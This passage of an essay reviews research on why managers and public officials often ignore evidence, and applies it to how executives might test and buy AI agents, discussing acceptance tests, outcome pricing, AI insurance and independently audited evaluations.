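Managers can also lack facts that are easy to get. In *The Value of Competitor Information* (2020), Hyunjin Kim worked with the review site Yelp to study 3,218 US businesses that offer manicures. Over 46% of the managers questioned couldn't name specific competitors or their prices, although phoning the nine nearest competitors took less than nine minutes. Canvassers visited a random group of the businesses and showed them how their prices compared with those of the nine nearest competitors. These businesses were 17% more likely than the rest to change their prices in the following months, and their prices moved closer to those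 of their nearest competitors.

In a follow-up experiment, Kim offered free price information to businesses that hadn't received it. Managers were more likely to sign up if they first had to assess how well they knew their competitors. Kim's explanation is that managers thought the information was important but believed they already had it. An executive who has read about AI all year could easily make the same mistake. Asking that executive how often a particular agent succeeds at the company's own work might help more than sending another report.

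### Cities that ignored their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as a clearer notice about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the message, their legal and communications colleagues approved it, and the staff received the results in plain language. Even so, the cities adopted the tested message after only 27% of the trials.

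The results themselves made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the others. It mattered far more whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Adopted after a significant benefit | Adopted after no significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent such a message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
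| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

A city that sent a tax notice every year was going to send the next one anyway, and could reword it if a trial produced a good result. But nobody was responsible for resending messages that researchers and staff had created for a trial, and 22 of the 23 successful new messages went unused. The numbers in the top row are small, so luck may explain part of the contrast there.

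Of the 15 staff who recalled the results, 14 did so correctly, so forgetting wasn't the obstacle. The gap was about as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage weren't the obstacle either.

Having somebody responsible for the result may help, but the evidence for this is weaker. Cities adopted 33% of messages when at least one person who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when nobody was. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits what city officials said when the researchers asked what would help them adopt successful messages. They rated priority from decision-makers as most helpful, and reminders and stronger evidence as least helpful.

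A company could therefore review its test results as part of a decision it already makes regularly, such as renewing a licence or setting next year's headcount, and name the person who has to present them. Timing probably matters, because a result that arrives a week after the board approves the headcount plan may go unused for a year. But none of these experiments varied the timing, so nobody knows how much difference it makes.

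In the cities, inertia mostly stopped people from doing something new, but with AI it can also prolong a mistake. A hiring freeze lasts until somebody ends it, so a bad test result that arrives after the freeze has begun may have no effect, much like a successful new letter that nobody has the job of sending.

### Large effects and weak methods

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 US local officials and staff saw pairs of imaginary programme evaluations and said which, if either, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the evaluations to measure how much each one affected the recommendations.

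| Change in the evaluation | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

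Participants gave a large effect about as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. They also rated the evidence for programmes with large effects as more credible, though the method was the same.

Only 0.7% of the people contacted took part, and their choices had no consequences. Still, the result suggests that publishing the scaffold, the sample size and the evaluator's name may not lead executives to discount a poorly supported score, because the officials had comparable details and mostly didn't use them. It is probably safer for the report's writer to make that adjustment first. The importer's report, for example, could open with the 72% of declarations that were acceptable and leave the 94% for a table further down.

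People may also react differently to good and bad news. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw new results and revised their estimates. They revised more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, although that finding is less certain. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect about 9% larger than someone who applied Bayes' rule to the same evidence. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

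Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials. The officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less than they should have. A study about 11 times as large as another counted for only 1.8 times as much relative to their prior beliefs.

Vivalt and Coville found two reasons for optimism. Participants took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, so "45 of 50 cases" may be more useful to an executive than "79% to 96%". When participants helped to decide how to divide real money between programmes, those who saw wider intervals for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less.

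### Comparisons and familiar units

In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 192 US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support each of several imaginary programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they achieved the final goal or only a step towards it.

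If officials valued programmes in proportion to their impact, they would pay ten times as much for ten times the impact. Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, which means officials would pay only about 2.1 times as much (10^0.33).

| Presentation | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the annual cost per person calculated | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
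| Two similar programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

The cost calculation added no new information, because officials could have done the division themselves. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, combining the two aids roughly doubled the improvement. Toma and Bell measured what people said a programme was worth, so it is unclear whether better presentation would change what people fund.

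For an agent, the equivalent of cost per person is cost per accepted job. A manager could use it to compare the agent, the agent with review, and the current staff in dollars. A rubric score doesn't allow this comparison because staff costs aren't measured in percentage points.

The choice of unit can also mislead. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. If an agent's success rate rises from 20% to 30%, a vendor can truthfully advertise a 50% improvement, and a buyer may not notice that the agent still fails 70% of the time.

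### From town halls to large companies

The people whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed expected companies to act on evidence more readily than cities, presumably because companies want to make a profit. But the few studies of companies that they list are not encouraging:

- None of ten sites of a US car rental company adopted prices that varied with a car's age after a trial of such prices.
- Among 132 football makers in Pakistan, 14% took up a more efficient production technique after seeing evidence for it.
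- Textile plants in India were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier.

Large companies employ analysts, so they are less likely than a nail salon to lack a basic fact altogether. More likely, the analyst knows it and the executive doesn't. A Brazilian mayor also has a lot of personal control over local policy, while a report to a chief executive may pass through several managers who want the project to succeed. Sending executives a better report would therefore probably produce less than the ten-point gain from the mayors' session.

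The decisions also differ in risk. A reminder letter is about as risky as buying a few software licences, but a large job cut is riskier. It should get more careful attention, but the executive proposing it also has more to lose from an unwelcome result.

Most of these studies gave people evidence in favour of doing something, whereas a low benchmark score is a reason not to do something, which an executive may already have promised to investors. The closest evidence comes from the 16 city trials in which no version of the message had a positive effect. Cities still adopted the tested message after four of them, though some may have had good reasons, such as clearer wording.

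### An experiment with executives

Experiments on how executives respond to AI test results are hard to find, and there may not be any yet. Neither of the two nearest studies tested whether evidence about an agent's success rate changes a decision to deploy it. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), 130 managers at a consulting firm judged slide decks, and only some of them knew which deck a person had made with GPT. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about what leads people to consult AI tools.

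Researchers could test this by sending a good evaluation report to a random half of a group of companies, but they would need many companies. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of companies that deploy, they would need about 350 in each half. If only 38% of executives read the report, the same share as the invited mayors who attended the session, the average rise would be 3.8 points and each half would need about 2,400.

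A better design would make comparisons within each company. Suppose 60 companies each choose ten jobs they might give to an agent, and an independent team tests the agent on all ten. The executives see five of the results, chosen at random, before they decide which jobs to hand over. The other five stay sealed until afterwards. Executives will tend to choose some suitable jobs even without the results, but if the results influence their decisions, their choices should match the results more closely for the five jobs whose results they saw.

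The same experiment could help separate ignorance from incentives. In half the companies, the board would also see the five results. If executives respond only when the board can see the results, a lack of information wasn't the main problem. Researchers could also vary the format, giving some executives a rubric score and others the cost per accepted job.

Some companies would refuse to leave results sealed, and those that agreed would probably be unusually interested in evidence. The experiment might therefore overestimate how much test results influence a typical company.

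### Making the evidence binding

Companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a test goes well or badly, so that nobody has to be persuaded afterwards. DellaVigna and colleagues mention online testing platforms that automatically adopt the most successful version of a page or message. Few decisions about agents could be that automatic, but contracts and approval rules can have a similar effect.

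An *acceptance test* makes payment depend on performance, so the buyer doesn't have to decide in advance whose claims to believe. In 1908 the US Army agreed to pay the Wright brothers $25,000 for an aeroplane if it passed a series of trial flights. The price would rise by 10% for each full mile per hour above 40 and fall by 10% for each one below, and the Army would reject anything slower than 36. The machine averaged about 42.5 miles per hour in 1909, so the Army paid $30,000.

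An acceptance test can also discourage vendors with weak products. Suppose a vendor spends $20,000 preparing for the test and earns $100,000 by passing, with the earlier pass mark of 45 successes in 50 cases. If its agent succeeds 90% of the time, it has a 62% chance of passing and gains $42,000 on average. If its agent succeeds 80% of the time, it has a 5% chance of passing and loses about $15,000 on average. A vendor that knows its agent succeeds only 80% of the time therefore has good reason not to bid.

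With *outcome pricing*, the buyer pays only for successful results. Intercom, which sells customer service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. Intercom can count a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

Outcome pricing also protects the buyer from only a small part of the cost of failure. In the earlier cost example, with a reviewer who catches 90% of failures, an agent that cost $20 per attempt and succeeded 40% of the time had an expected cost of $218 per job. The expected cost is the same if the vendor charges $50 per success instead. If the success rate turns out to be 20%, the cost rises to $274 with per-attempt pricing and $264 with per-success pricing. The vendor absorbs $10 of the extra $56, and the buyer pays the rest in repeated work and missed errors.

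Payment by results worked poorly in at least one well-known case. In 1970 the US government paid six companies to teach reading and mathematics in 18 school districts, with fees that depended on pupils' test scores. Overall, the pupils did no better than those in ordinary classes. In an earlier project in Texarkana, the contractor had taught pupils some of the test questions. A buyer who pays by outcome therefore needs to control how outcomes are measured.

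Insurance is better suited to rare, expensive errors. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before the insurers agree to cover it. A high premium or a refusal gives a finance department the result of that assessment in terms it already uses. This kind of insurance is probably too new for anyone to know whether it makes companies more careful, and it doesn't show whether a company can manage with fewer staff.

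A board can also set its own *approval rule*, such as forbidding job cuts in the claims department until agents have handled nine in ten routine claims without correction for three months. An executive who wants to announce the cuts has a reason to make sure the agents work, but also a reason to influence the test.

Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The plants had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors. Auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of the auditors' readings checked. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants reduced their pollution.

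A board could have its audit committee choose and pay the people who test an AI agent, and have someone else regrade a random sample of their results. It should also set rules in advance for when an agent can be retested, because a good agent can fail by bad luck and a much better model may be on sale a few months later.
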